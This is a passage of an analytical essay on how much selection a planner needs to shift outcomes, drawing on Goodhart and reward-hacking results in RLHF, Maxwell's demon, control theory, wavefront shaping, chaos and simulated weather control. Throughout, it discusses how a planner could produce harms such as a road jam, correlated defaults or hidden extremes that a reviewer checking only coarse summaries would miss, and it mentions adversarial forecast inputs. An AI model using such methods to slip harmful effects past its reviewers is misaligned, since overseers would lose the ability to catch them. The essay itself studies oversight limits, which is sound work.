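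The obvious objection is that a game receives no inputs, rather than random ones, when the player walks away. If we take this as the reference distribution, every key press has a reference probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and the theorem is true but sets no limit. The van example has the same weakness. If the depot would otherwise have used the clerk's alphabetical list, every other schedule had a probability of zero, and the jam requires infinitely many bits of selection instead of 30.

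How much selection it takes to shift an average also depends on the reference distribution. A person with a heater can speed up 10²³ molecules by flipping one switch. Warm gas is astronomically unlikely if the reference distribution covers only the cold gas, but if it includes a switch that is on half the time, warm gas has a probability of one half and the person has applied one bit of selection. The coin calculation assumed that the coins land independently. A recession breaks the same assumption for a bank's pool of loans because it affects them all at once. A single line in a plan can also affect every part of a system, for example by changing a price that all customers pay, and then the system's size does not make its average hard to shift.

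Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raise this problem against Yudkowsky's measure. One imagines two buttons, the first of which produces the best possible world and the second a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the person who presses the first gets a vastly higher score under the measure. The commenter concludes that working out the default distribution is essentially the entire problem. Another replies that the measure is supposed to depend on a person's beliefs, because it expresses how surprised we would be by the outcome if we thought nobody was steering toward it.

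The reply seems good enough for coarse review. The reviewer's prediction already depends on some distribution over schedules, so we can ask how far a planner must depart from that distribution. The answer depends on the reviewer as well as the planner, so a different reviewer could get a different number.

### Heavy tails

The bound for averages assumes that extreme values are very rare, so it fails for heavy-tailed distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Its first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, a planner can raise the mean to any higher value while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

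Suppose the chance of a plan losing more than t thousand dollars is 1/t², for every t above 1. The average loss is then $2,000. If a planner makes one plan in 100 lose more than $1 million, instead of one in a million, and leaves the rest to chance, the average loss rises to about $22,000. The selection pressure is only 0.08 nats. The planner could instead make one plan in 100,000 lose more than $1 billion, where chance alone would give one in a trillion. The average loss is again about $22,000, but the pressure falls to 0.00015 nats. An auditor who read a thousand of these plans would have a 99% chance of seeing none that lose more than $1 billion.

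When losses are heavy-tailed, a planner can raise the average loss while staying close to the reference distribution by making the disaster larger and rarer at the same time. To add c to the average, it needs a loss of size t with a probability of about c/t. If q is the reference probability of a loss that large, the resulting KL divergence from the reference is roughly (c/t) × ln(c/(tq)) nats. If q follows a power law such as 1/t², the logarithm grows slowly, so the factor 1/t brings the divergence toward zero as t increases. If q shrinks exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the factor 1/t. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on the KL divergence always limits the mean, and that the shift in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

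When losses are heavy-tailed, it takes little selection to raise the average loss through a very small chance of an enormous one. Guaranteeing a particular disaster still takes much more. For a loss of more than $1 billion, it takes ln(10¹²), or about 28 nats.

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. They also penalize KL divergence from the original model, to keep the trained model from drifting too far toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some versions of the language model can earn arbitrarily high average scores with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

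The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. The rewards Kwa and colleagues measured also looked mostly light-tailed. They tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on tens of thousands of texts and searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The original language model was so unlikely to write the best text they found that producing it just 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and barely raised the average reward. They warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data and that future reward models may have them.

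### Best-of-n under heavy tails

A planner that picks the best of n random drafts can't exploit heavy tails as freely, because this makes no outcome more than n times as likely. In the loss example, the planner made million-dollar losses 10,000 times as likely and billion-dollar losses ten million times as likely. Picking the worst of 1,000 random drafts would make either loss at most 1,000 times as likely.

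In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much choosing the best of n samples can gain. They assume that the chance of a value above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), apart from constants. A bell curve has θ = 2, and θ below 1 gives heavy tails. Under this assumption the gain grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so they conclude that best-of-n selection avoids the worst form of the problem.

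However, the assumption excludes power laws. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², the best of n samples grows in proportion to √n. The following table compares four distributions, all with a mean of 2.

| Reference distribution | Average of the best of 1,000 | Average of the best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Exponential tail (θ = 1) | 15 | 29 |
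| Heavy tail with θ = 1/2 | 58 | 209 |
| Power law, 1/t² | 56 | 1,772 |

With a thousand drafts, the last two distributions give almost the same result, but with a million the power law is more than eight times worse. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a scoring flaw affecting only the top fraction δ of drafts has little effect on the outcome until n is about 1/δ. A developer who tests a system by picking the best of a thousand drafts therefore learns very little about what would happen when picking from a million.

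Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the KL penalty in training with one based on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outcomes whose probability has risen by a large factor. Under their assumption about the tails, limiting this divergence also limits the average gain. The strictest version of the measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability has risen. For choosing the best of n samples, this is at most ln n. Quantilizers, a proposed type of AI design, build in a cap of this kind.

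Selection can also go wrong when nobody intends it to. For instance, the critics in Drexler's open agency apply selection pressure whenever they use imperfect scores to discard drafts. Gui and colleagues model each score as the draft's true value plus an independent error, assume that the true value has an upper limit, and ask what happens as n grows.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chosen draft's value approaches the best possible. If the errors have exponential tails, it levels off somewhere above that of the average draft. If they are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the average, because a very high score then almost always comes from a large error. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also finds that best-of-n selection is riskier with heavy tails and recommends more cautious selection in that case. Its scores have a fixed maximum, though, so a heavy tail there means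 that many drafts score close to the maximum.

Light-tailed errors are not always safe either. Kwa and colleagues can guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of the true value, which they doubt holds in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. But Gui and colleagues give a counterexample in their own setting. If the errors follow a bell curve but are largest for the worst drafts, the highest scores tend to go to bad drafts, and picking the highest-scoring of many drafts can be worse than picking at random.

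Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public collections of model answers labeled for correctness. They covered five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. But with only 32 answers per question, a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of answers would hardly ever have shown up.

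## What a planner must know and control

Putting a jam at 10:17 into the van schedule takes 40 bits of selection, which the planner supplies by writing the schedule. Moving all the air in a room to one side takes about one bit per molecule, and the planner can't supply those bits by writing a schedule. It would have to find out where the molecules are and steer them, or else push them as a group. Premise 3 is that the planner can find an atypical microstate and bring it about. Whether this is true depends on what the planner can measure and set directly.

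### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided in half by a wall with a tiny door. A being that can see single molecules, now called Maxwell's demon, opens the door only when a fast molecule comes from the left or a slow one from the right. The right half becomes hot and the left half cold, and a heat engine could run on the difference. The demon has done no work on the gas, yet the gas's entropy has fallen, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

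Leo Szilard reduced the problem in 1929 to a box that holds a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which side the molecule is on. It then lets the molecule push the partition toward the empty side, and the moving partition lifts a weight. The energy comes from heat in the walls. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the molecule can move through the whole box again and the demon can start over. Each round yields at most kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Each round also uses one bit of information, which side the molecule is on, because without it the demon can't tell which way the partition will move or where to attach the weight.

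The molecule ends each round as it began, but the demon's memory holds a record of where the molecule was. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, credit Charles Bennett with the point that the demon must erase this record to complete a cycle. The erasure uses up all the work the demon gained, which is the usual explanation of why the demon doesn't break the second law.

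These energy requirements are tiny. At room temperature kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a demon that moved a whole mole of gas into the left half of its box, at one bit per molecule, would need about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to warm a cup of water by less than two degrees. Collecting and acting on about 6 × 10²³ bits is the demon's real difficulty.

A piston can also squeeze the gas into the left half, and no measurement is needed. If the piston moves slowly and the gas stays at room temperature, this takes the same 1.7 kilojoules, which the gas releases to its surroundings as heat. But the plan has to include the piston, so a reviewer is likely to see it in the outline.

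The demon resembles a planner in that it works through details a thermometer can't show. But the demon's molecules are already moving, so it has to measure them before it can sort them. The van planner decides when the vans leave, so it doesn't need to find out when they would otherwise have left.

### Reading and overwriting

An open-loop plan is a list of actions fixed in advance. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on measurements taken along the way. Cao and Feito describe a particle that hops at random along a line while a force pushes it to the left. A controller checks where the particle is and raises a barrier behind it each time it has moved far enough to the right. The particle moves right against the force, although the barriers do no work on it. Barriers raised on a fixed timetable could not achieve this, because the controller would not know which side of the barrier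 the particle was on.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much a controller can gain from its measurements. They describe uncertainty about a system by its Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit before we look at it, and a coin whose face we know has none. If the reference distribution gives every state the same probability, removing a bit of entropy from it amounts to applying one bit of selection pressure. Their theorem is

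ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes from the system. ΔH(open) is the most entropy an open-loop controller could remove with the same set of actions, and I is the information, in bits, that the closed-loop controller has gathered about the system.

Suppose the system is one fair bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without reading the bit, the controller can't reduce its entropy, because a fair bit is still fair after a flip, so ΔH(open) is zero. If the controller reads the bit and flips it only when it is a 1, the bit always ends up as 0. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows.

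Errors in the reading reduce the gain. In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the same controller uses a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the final bit is also wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed only 0.53 bits, which is the amount of information in the reading. Cao and Feito prove that over many rounds, each measurement helps only by the information that earlier ones had not revealed.

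The second paper also gives a short proof of the theorem. A measurement lowers the average uncertainty about the system by I bits. Once the controller has the result, it acts like an open-loop controller that starts from this narrower range of possibilities, so its action can remove at most ΔH(open) more. An onlooker who doesn't know the result is at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller, so the total reduction can't exceed I + ΔH(open).

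If the controller can also set the bit to 0 whatever its previous value, it can remove a full bit of entropy without reading the bit, so ΔH(open) rises from zero to one. Touchette and Lloyd point out that controllers need information only when their actions merely rearrange the possible states. An action that merges several states into one needs no information about the old state, but it releases heat into its surroundings, as the piston does.

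Writing a van schedule is overwriting, so all 100,000 bits of selection fall under ΔH(open), and the theorem does not require the planner to measure anything. The planner does need to know that the road jams at 40 vans a minute and that the drivers keep to their times, but it can learn both facts once and use them every day.

A planner that wants many of a bank's borrowers to default in the same month has a harder task, because it can't write their defaults into a plan. It could study each borrower to find out who is close to defaulting, which is the demon's method. Or it could strain all of them at once, such as by raising their interest rates, which works like the piston and would probably appear in a summary.

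Occasionally one action is enough, even without detailed knowledge of the system, because the system already contains hidden order. In a spin echo, the experimenter applies the second radio pulse to all the nuclei alike, without measuring any of them first.

### Passwords

The theorem seems to suggest that a planner can do little without learning much. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, examined a similar idea in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He conjectured that observing n extra bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimization.

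His first example fits the conjecture. The outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden bit set by a fair coin toss, and 1 if it doesn't. Unless the system can see the bit and so choose the outcome, 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever it does.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from the commenter Yair Halberstadt. Suppose a channel delivers a million-bit message only if it comes with the correct password, a random 50-bit string, and otherwise delivers a zero. A system that has to guess the password succeeds once in about 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it controls roughly a billionth of a bit of the output. Observing the 50-bit password raises its control to a million bits.

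Knowing even a one-bit password can greatly increase how much of a message a system gets through. A system that knows the password gets a million bits through, while one that guesses is right half the time and averages about 500,000. The gain grows with the length of the message, without limit. A follow-up post, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, also concludes that the gain can be arbitrarily large, but only where the world is already arranged so that a small piece of knowledge releases a large effect, as other people have arranged it for a bank account or a safe.

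This result does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's, because the two results use different measures. Wentworth counts the bits an observer could learn about a system's randomly assigned goal from the outcome. This number is large when the system can produce many different outcomes on request. Touchette and Lloyd measure how far a controller narrows the range of outcomes. In the password example, the output is almost certainly zero without the password and certainly the chosen message with it. Because the output is predictable in both cases, the password barely changes its entropy, even though it changes which output occurs.

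Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH(open) as the most entropy that an open-loop controller could remove from any starting distribution. This definition matters if we change the example so that the channel leads to a register that already holds a million random bits, and a wrong password leaves them as they are. Someone who guesses removes almost no entropy, while someone who has learned the 50-bit password removes a million bits by overwriting the register. The theorem still holds because the possible starting distributions include one in which the lock is set to a known password. From there, an open-loop controller can overwrite the register without measuring anything, so ΔH(open) is already a million bits and the limit is a million plus 50.

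The theorem strictly limits Maxwell's demon but only weakly limits a planner inside an organization. Companies have many controls that take very little information to operate. For example, a single approval code can release a large payment or install new software on every machine. How much a planner has observed is therefore a poor guide to how much it can do.

A wrong guess at a password gives no hint about the right one, so a planner facing 50 unknown bits can't work them out one at a time. In many physical systems, a partly right action gets partway to the desired result, so a planner can learn to control them by trial and error.

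### Light through white paint

White paint is opaque because its grains scatter light repeatedly until the light has lost its original direction. The average brightness behind a thin layer follows a diffusion equation, as does the spread of ink in water. *Controlling the Propagation of Light in Disordered Scattering Media* (Vellekoop, 2008) describes experiments in which Vellekoop and Allard Mosk made such a layer focus light to a point.

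The sample was a layer of white titanium dioxide pigment about 10 micrometers thick, in which light scatters hundreds of times before it gets through. A laser beam passing through it produces speckle, a random pattern of bright and dark spots. Light reaches each point behind the layer along a huge number of paths. The waves arrive out of step and mostly cancel, so nearly every incoming wave produces a similar faint, grainy pattern.

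Before the laser light reached the paint, it bounced off a liquid crystal display that the researchers had divided into 3,228 segments. Each segment could delay its part of the wave by anything from zero to a full cycle. A camera behind the paint measured the brightness at one chosen spot. For each segment in turn, a computer tried the possible delays, recorded the one that made the spot brightest, and reset the segment. After testing them all, it set every segment to its best delay at once. The waves then arrived at the spot in step, making it about 1,000 times brighter than the average before shaping.

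The computer needed to measure only how each of its 3,228 controls affected one spot. It could test them separately because the contributions from different segments add together. It never had the grains' positions. Vellekoop notes that physicists don't know those positions either, and that exact solutions to the equations for light exist only for very simple shapes. A planner with only one attempt could not run these tests and would need an accurate model of the paint.

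With ten brightness readings per segment, the procedure took about 32,000 readings and a little over an hour. The probability that a random speckle is more than x times as bright as average is about e⁻ˣ, so a random wave would make a particular spot 1,000 times brighter with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Making this certain takes about 1,000 nats of selection. If the researchers had used their 32,000 readings to test random waves, they could have expected the best one to give about 11 times the average brightness.

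In theory, the gain grows in proportion to the number of segments, because N waves in step produce N times the average brightness of N waves with random timing. For N segments, the gain is (π/4)(N − 1) + 1. The factor π/4 appears because the segments contribute unequally and the display adjusts only their delays. The gain Vellekoop measured rose almost in a straight line and then leveled off at about 1,000, although the formula gives about 2,500 for 3,228 segments.

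In *Ultrahigh enhancement of light focusing through disordered media controlled by Megapixel modes*, Yu, Lee and Park (2017) focused light through two diffusing sheets using a chip with 1,048,576 tiny, separately controlled mirrors. They shone about two million test patterns through the sheets, calculated which mirrors made the target spot dimmer, and switched those mirrors off. After 73 minutes, the spot was on average about 101,000 times brighter than the background, or 61% of the theoretical maximum for mirrors that can only be on or off.

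Optical phase conjugation, a related technique, resembles Loschmidt's reversal. Experimenters record scattered light from a source at the target and send back a reversed copy, which converges on the source. Yu and colleagues cite a gain of 120,000 from this method.

### One spot, several spots and the total

The gain at each spot shrinks if the planner wants several bright spots. When Vellekoop and Mosk aimed for five at once, each became about 200 times brighter, roughly a fifth of the gain they had achieved with one.

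Schehr and Yılmaz (2025), in *Largest eigenvalue statistics of wavefront shaping in complex scattering media*, calculated how the gain is divided among targets. The average gain per target is a little more than the number of controlled inputs divided by the number of targets. With 1,000 inputs, their formulas give a gain of 1,000 for one target, 518 for two and 353 for three. They found that the predicted average gains closely matched measurements of a zinc oxide layer, using up to 1,000 inputs and five targets. As the number of inputs grew, however, the measured gain varied more between choices of inputs and targets than they had predicted.

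With very many targets, the gain almost disappears. A simpler formula for large numbers, which assumes that all the paths are independent, gives a gain of (1 + √(inputs/targets))². With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 targets, this is 1.21, so the planner can raise the targets' average brightness by only 21%. In a similar example from Yu and colleagues, making a focus of one square micrometer 1,000 times brighter than its surroundings only doubles the total light in a square 32 micrometers wide.

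The coarse variable here is the total light that gets through the layer, which Vellekoop also measured. The zinc oxide layers in these experiments were about 6 and 11 micrometers thick. The chosen spot became roughly 700 times brighter, while the total rose by at most 40%. That increase was a side effect, since the computer was programmed to brighten only the spot.

Part of the reason is that the total light transmitted can't exceed the light sent in. About 24% of the light came through the thicker layer without any shaping, so shaping could have increased the total at most about fourfold. The brightness at a single spot can increase far more, because shaping can redirect light there from everywhere else.

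However, the total is hard to change only as long as the planner controls a small part of the wave. Vellekoop achieved at most 21% of perfect control. Theory predicts that a perfectly shaped focusing wave would send two-thirds of its light through the layer, whatever the thickness, and extrapolating his measurements gives 68%. If a much thicker layer normally lets through 1% of the light, a perfect focusing wave would raise the total 67-fold. The physicist O. N. Dorokhov had predicted that some electron waves pass completely through a metal wire, however long it is.

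### Noise and movement

A planner that learns by trial and error has to detect the effect of each trial. With 3,228 segments, adjusting one of them raises and lowers the brightness of the spot by only about 3.5% of its original average, which camera noise can hide. Vellekoop therefore tried adjusting a random half of the segments together, choosing a new half each time. This makes the effect of each step much easier to see and speeds up early progress, but one bad reading can give half the segments the wrong delay and wipe out the whole gain.

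The shaped wave also works for only one arrangement of grains. When Vellekoop shifted a zinc oxide layer sideways by 0.6 micrometers, less than a hundredth of the width of a human hair, the extra light disappeared. In the titanium dioxide experiment, small drifts changed the speckle pattern over about an hour and a half. Testing all the segments took over an hour, so the first settings were going out of date by the time the last were found. This is the main reason the gain leveled off at 1,000, though it exceeded 2,000 on quieter nights.

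Vellekoop calculated that the best possible gain for this method is about 0.64 times the number of segments the computer can test before the pattern changes. Beyond a certain point, adding segments makes the result worse, because the earlier settings become outdated while the computer tests the rest. The gain was only 64 through a fresh daisy petal but 630 through a dried one, which presumably stayed stiller. In living tissue with blood flow, the pattern changes in about a hundredth of a second, and Vellekoop estimated that the fastest equipment of the time could reach a gain of about 50.

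Unreliable execution also limits the van planner. Suppose each van leaves at a random minute up to half an hour before or after its scheduled time. About 600 vans leave in a typical hour. Without changing any hourly total on the reviewer's sheet, the planner can schedule 600 vans for 10:59 and 600 for 11:00, which is about the worst bunching the totals allow. But the actual departures will spread over an hour at about 20 a minute, and the chance that 40 leave together is only about 1 in 500. That is far more likely than under the lottery, but the planner can't rely on it.

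A closed-loop plan avoids this problem. If a dispatcher holds vans at the gate until 40 are waiting and then releases them together, the road jams no matter how late the drivers are. The dispatcher only has to count vans and needs no information about individual drivers. The schedule can be as harmless as the clerk's alphabetical list, so a reviewer who checked every van's departure time would still miss the jam unless the plan also stated what happens at the gate.

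## How chaotic weather both erases and amplifies a planner's influence

Late drivers make the van planner's timing less exact, but the error doesn't grow. A van that leaves ten minutes late is still about ten minutes late at its first stop. In a chaotic system, which the atmosphere very likely is, a small error grows until it changes the large-scale outcome. Chaos can make a planner's careful choice of details worthless, but it can also let a planner steer a very large system with small pushes.

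### Billiard balls and unmeasured digits

John Wentworth, who devised the password example, explains chaos with a billiard table on which the balls roll without friction and bounce without losing energy. A player shoots along a line of evenly spaced balls, with an aim that is off by a tiny angle Δθ. The first ball travels a distance L and hits the second off-center by about LΔθ. The second ball's direction is then off by about (L/2R)Δθ, where R is the radius of a ball. Each further collision multiplies the error by L/2R.

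Pool balls are about 57 mm across. If their centers are 57 cm apart, L/2R is 10. An aiming error of a billionth of a radian would put the first ball less than a nanometer off line when it reached the second. Eight collisions later, the error would be a tenth of a radian, or nearly six degrees, about enough to miss the next ball.

In this example, each collision makes the balls' positions depend on one more decimal digit of the starting angle, and soon they depend on digits that nobody has measured. The motion is deterministic and reversible, so it destroys no information, but what we knew at the start is now about how the digits we can measure relate to the digits we can't. Wentworth compares this to learning only that two coins tossed in secret match, which leaves us not knowing how either coin landed.

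Collisions conserve the total energy, however, so if we know it to within 1% at the start, we still know it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For a gas, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules are enough to calculate the pressure and temperature. Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would predict a gas from the same few coarse variables that physicists use and treat everything else as random, because its measurements would have limited precision.

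He uses a random function to show how quickly missing details ruin a prediction. The function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and a coin toss sets the output for each possible input. Suppose we know the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to fill in the missing bits, and very nearly half of them give an output of 1. On average, we know less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit about the output. Nearly all functions with this many inputs behave this way. A majority vote is an exception, because a few unknown votes rarely change the result.

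The example assumes we can only watch. A planner that could set the 50 bits would need about two tries to find a setting that gives the output it wants.

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* extends the idea to information that passes through many stages, like a whispered message in the game of telephone. In the limit of many stages, the only information that survives is what deterministic constraints, such as conservation of energy in a gas, carry perfectly from one stage to the next. But the theorem doesn't determine how many coarse variables a system needs. Wentworth admits that the summary of a mole of variables might be only ten million numbers shorter than the full list, which would make it useless. We know only from experience that summaries of real systems are usually far shorter than that.

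One commenter replied that the account fits people less well than gases. Genes affect a person for a lifetime, and noise doesn't erase those effects, because the body keeps copying the genes digitally. Someone who wants to keep an object can also put it in a house and lock the door. Another commenter answered that genes are still a good coarse description, because a summary can cover a small part of a system.

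Chaos erases details only where nothing maintains them. A van schedule stored on a computer doesn't drift, because the hardware restores each bit to a clean 0 or 1 before small disturbances can add up. A planner can therefore preserve a departure time of 10:17 for years without knowing anything about the air molecules in the depot.

### Pinball and the butterfly plan

Some researchers have used chaos to argue that there are limits to what a superintelligence could do. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the board. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

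AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, although the statistics of their motion can remain predictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a familiar story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that leads its keeper to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. This is an open-loop plan. If the chain runs through anything chaotic, the remark will probably change the future, but the AI can't choose how.

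*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument would also show, wrongly, that people can't make useful plans, since they live among chaotic systems too. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that an AI asked for plans would come up with ones that don't depend on unpredictable events. According to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, professional pinball players similarly avoid the chaotic parts of the board and score mostly where they can predict the ball's path.

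These replies seem right about what a capable planner could achieve overall. But they also imply that it has fewer options, because it has to produce an atypical outcome through the predictable parts of the world. For example, it could use the depot's schedule to jam the road but couldn't rely on a remark to the night watchman.

### Controlling chaos

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed a way to control a chaotic system by using its sensitivity to small changes. Such a system keeps passing near states or cycles that would last forever if nothing disturbed them, but they are unstable, so it soon moves away again. A controller can wait until the system comes near one and then keep it there with tiny adjustments.

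A simple example is the logistic map mentioned earlier, x → 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there. If x is slightly off, each step roughly doubles its distance from 0.75. Suppose a controller can change the multiplier 4 a little. When x comes within 0.01 of 0.75, the controller replaces the 4 with 0.75/[x(1 − x)] for one step. The new multiplier is within 3% of 4, and it makes the next value exactly 0.75.

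The controller has to wait about 130 steps on average for x to come that close. If its adjustments had to be ten times smaller, the wait would be about ten times longer.

Suppose the controller can measure x only to within a millionth. If it adjusts the multiplier once and then stops measuring, the remaining error doubles at every step, and x varies over its whole range again within about 20 steps. If it measures x and adjusts the multiplier at every step, x stays within about two millionths of 0.75 indefinitely. After the first adjustment, the controller never has to change the multiplier by more than about one part in 100,000.

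### Proposals to steer the weather

In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed that people might control the global weather in a similar way. They would slightly disturb the atmosphere in carefully calculated places, then use new observations and forecasts to choose the next disturbance. Hoffman, John Henderson and several colleagues later used a standard forecasting method to calculate which change to a simulated tropical cyclone would best reduce wind damage, assuming that people could intervene only once.

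Attempts on real storms have been less sophisticated. In 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther to try to weaken the storm by seeding its clouds. A long American research program, Project STORMFURY, followed but never confirmed that seeding works. Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, write that no study has controlled severe weather in the real world. The successes described below were all in computer simulations.

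Ohtsuka and colleagues simulated rain from a bubble of warm air in a vertical slice of the atmosphere. They ran the model 3,880 times, changing the starting conditions at one grid point each time, to see how each change affected the rain. They then calculated a small set of changes that should reduce the total rainfall everywhere by 10%. When they applied these changes together, the simulated rainfall came close to the target. The errors were larger when the target was a 20% reduction.

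This was an open-loop plan, and it worked because the simulation was short and the changes were small. Ohtsuka and colleagues also knew the starting conditions exactly, because they had set them. They note that the method fails once chaotic effects become important.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, criticize earlier work for relying on "perfect model" experiments. In these, researchers run a model once without any intervention, treat the result as what would truly have happened, and compare it with a second run that includes the intervention. Many of these runs last longer than anyone can forecast real weather, so the researchers are assuming unlimited predictability. A small push can therefore look effective in the model even though nobody could have calculated it for a real storm.

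Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a fairer test in 2022, called a control simulation experiment. One run of the model stands in for nature, and the controller receives only imperfect observations of it. The controller estimates the current state from these observations, makes forecasts and adds small pushes to the hidden run. Miyoshi and Sun tried this on Edward Lorenz's set of three equations, whose solution moves irregularly between two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. The controller ran forecasts from slightly different starting points, picked the best and the worst, and used the difference between them to choose the direction of the push. It kept the system on one wing.

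### Preventing extremes in a model atmosphere

Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme weather modification*, applied the same kind of test to a larger model called Lorenz-96. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, like weather readings taken around a circle of latitude. The variable at position k changes at the rate

(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + 8

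The first term lets neighboring positions affect one another, the second damps each variable, and the 8 is a constant driving force. Sawada wanted to prevent values above 12, which occur about 0.1% of the time.

The controller observed 20 of the 40 variables every six hours of model time, with a typical error of 1 in each reading. It ran up to 40 copies of the model from slightly different starting points to represent its uncertainty. It acted only if their average forecast for one day ahead included a value above 12.

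To calculate the push, Sawada adapted the ensemble Kalman filter, a method forecasters use to correct a model when a new observation arrives. The filter corrects each variable by an amount that depends on how the variables vary together across the copies. Sawada gave it an imaginary observation that tomorrow's value at the threatened position would be 12, and used the resulting correction to today's state as the push. He then set the smaller parts of the push to zero so the controller disturbed only a few positions.

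The experiment covered 146,000 steps, or a century of model time. Pushes at fewer than three positions substantially reduced the most extreme values. At the gentlest settings, the average push had a total size below 0.16, about a sixth of the error in a single reading. Even so, these pushes reduced the extremes: the level that the variables exceed only 0.001% of the time fell by 0.2 to 0.6.

Pushes at randomly chosen positions did not achieve comparable results. The controller also performed much worse with only 20 or 10 copies of the model. It then estimated both the current state and the effect of its pushes poorly, so it made larger and more frequent pushes.

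The overall distribution of values hardly changed, so a reviewer who checked only the averages over the century would not have noticed that a controller was removing the extremes. This controller was preventing harm, but the same reviewer could also miss one that was causing it.

### A simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues moved from this toy model to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. The simulated region was 2,000 km on each side, with grid points 5 km apart horizontally and 50 vertical levels. They created 101 sets of starting conditions that differed slightly in humidity. One set, chosen at random, represented the real atmosphere, and the controller used the other 100.

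Every hour for 72 hours, the controller received readings of wind, humidity and temperature from every second grid point, horizontally and vertically, and the storm's central pressure. It forecast one hour ahead and removed some water vapor from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye. The aim was to weaken the storm modestly by raising its lowest pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

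Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, from drying nearly all the air near the surface around the storm to drying only a few places. Five weakened the cyclone to a similar degree and reduced wind speeds, but the most localized setting failed. In the more localized of the successful settings, the controller removed vapor about 250 km from the center. As a result, less moist air rose around the eye and released less of the heat that feeds the storm. The controller had no built-in theory of cyclones and found these places from its forecasts.

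At any one time, the area that the controller dried could be smaller than 1,000 km², whereas earlier researchers who studied weakening cyclones by cooling the ocean concluded that about 100,000 km² would have to be cooled. But the controller had to keep changing where it acted as the storm developed, which Sawada and colleagues concede would be difficult in practice. The drying was also substantial. Removing about 0.5 grams of vapor per kilogram of air corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25% to 50%.

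Hiding the true state from the controller only partly addresses the "perfect model" criticism. The controller still used the same model that generated its "nature", so its forecasts had none of the errors that come from misunderstanding the real atmosphere. Its observations were also far denser than those available over a real ocean. The study has only one hidden storm, and Sawada and colleagues leave the overall success rate to later work. They say they aimed to provide a method for exploring control, and they don't claim that people can control cyclones.

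### Steering the forecast

A planner that wants people to act as if a storm were coming can change the forecast, which takes much less physical effort than creating a storm. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) shows how to do this to forecasts from GenCast, an AI weather model from Google.

GenCast starts from an estimate of the global weather that forecasters assemble from satellites, weather stations and other sources. At the resolution used in the study, this estimate contains more than five million numbers. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how small changes to these numbers would affect the forecast for a chosen place two days later. They then improved the changes over 50 rounds.

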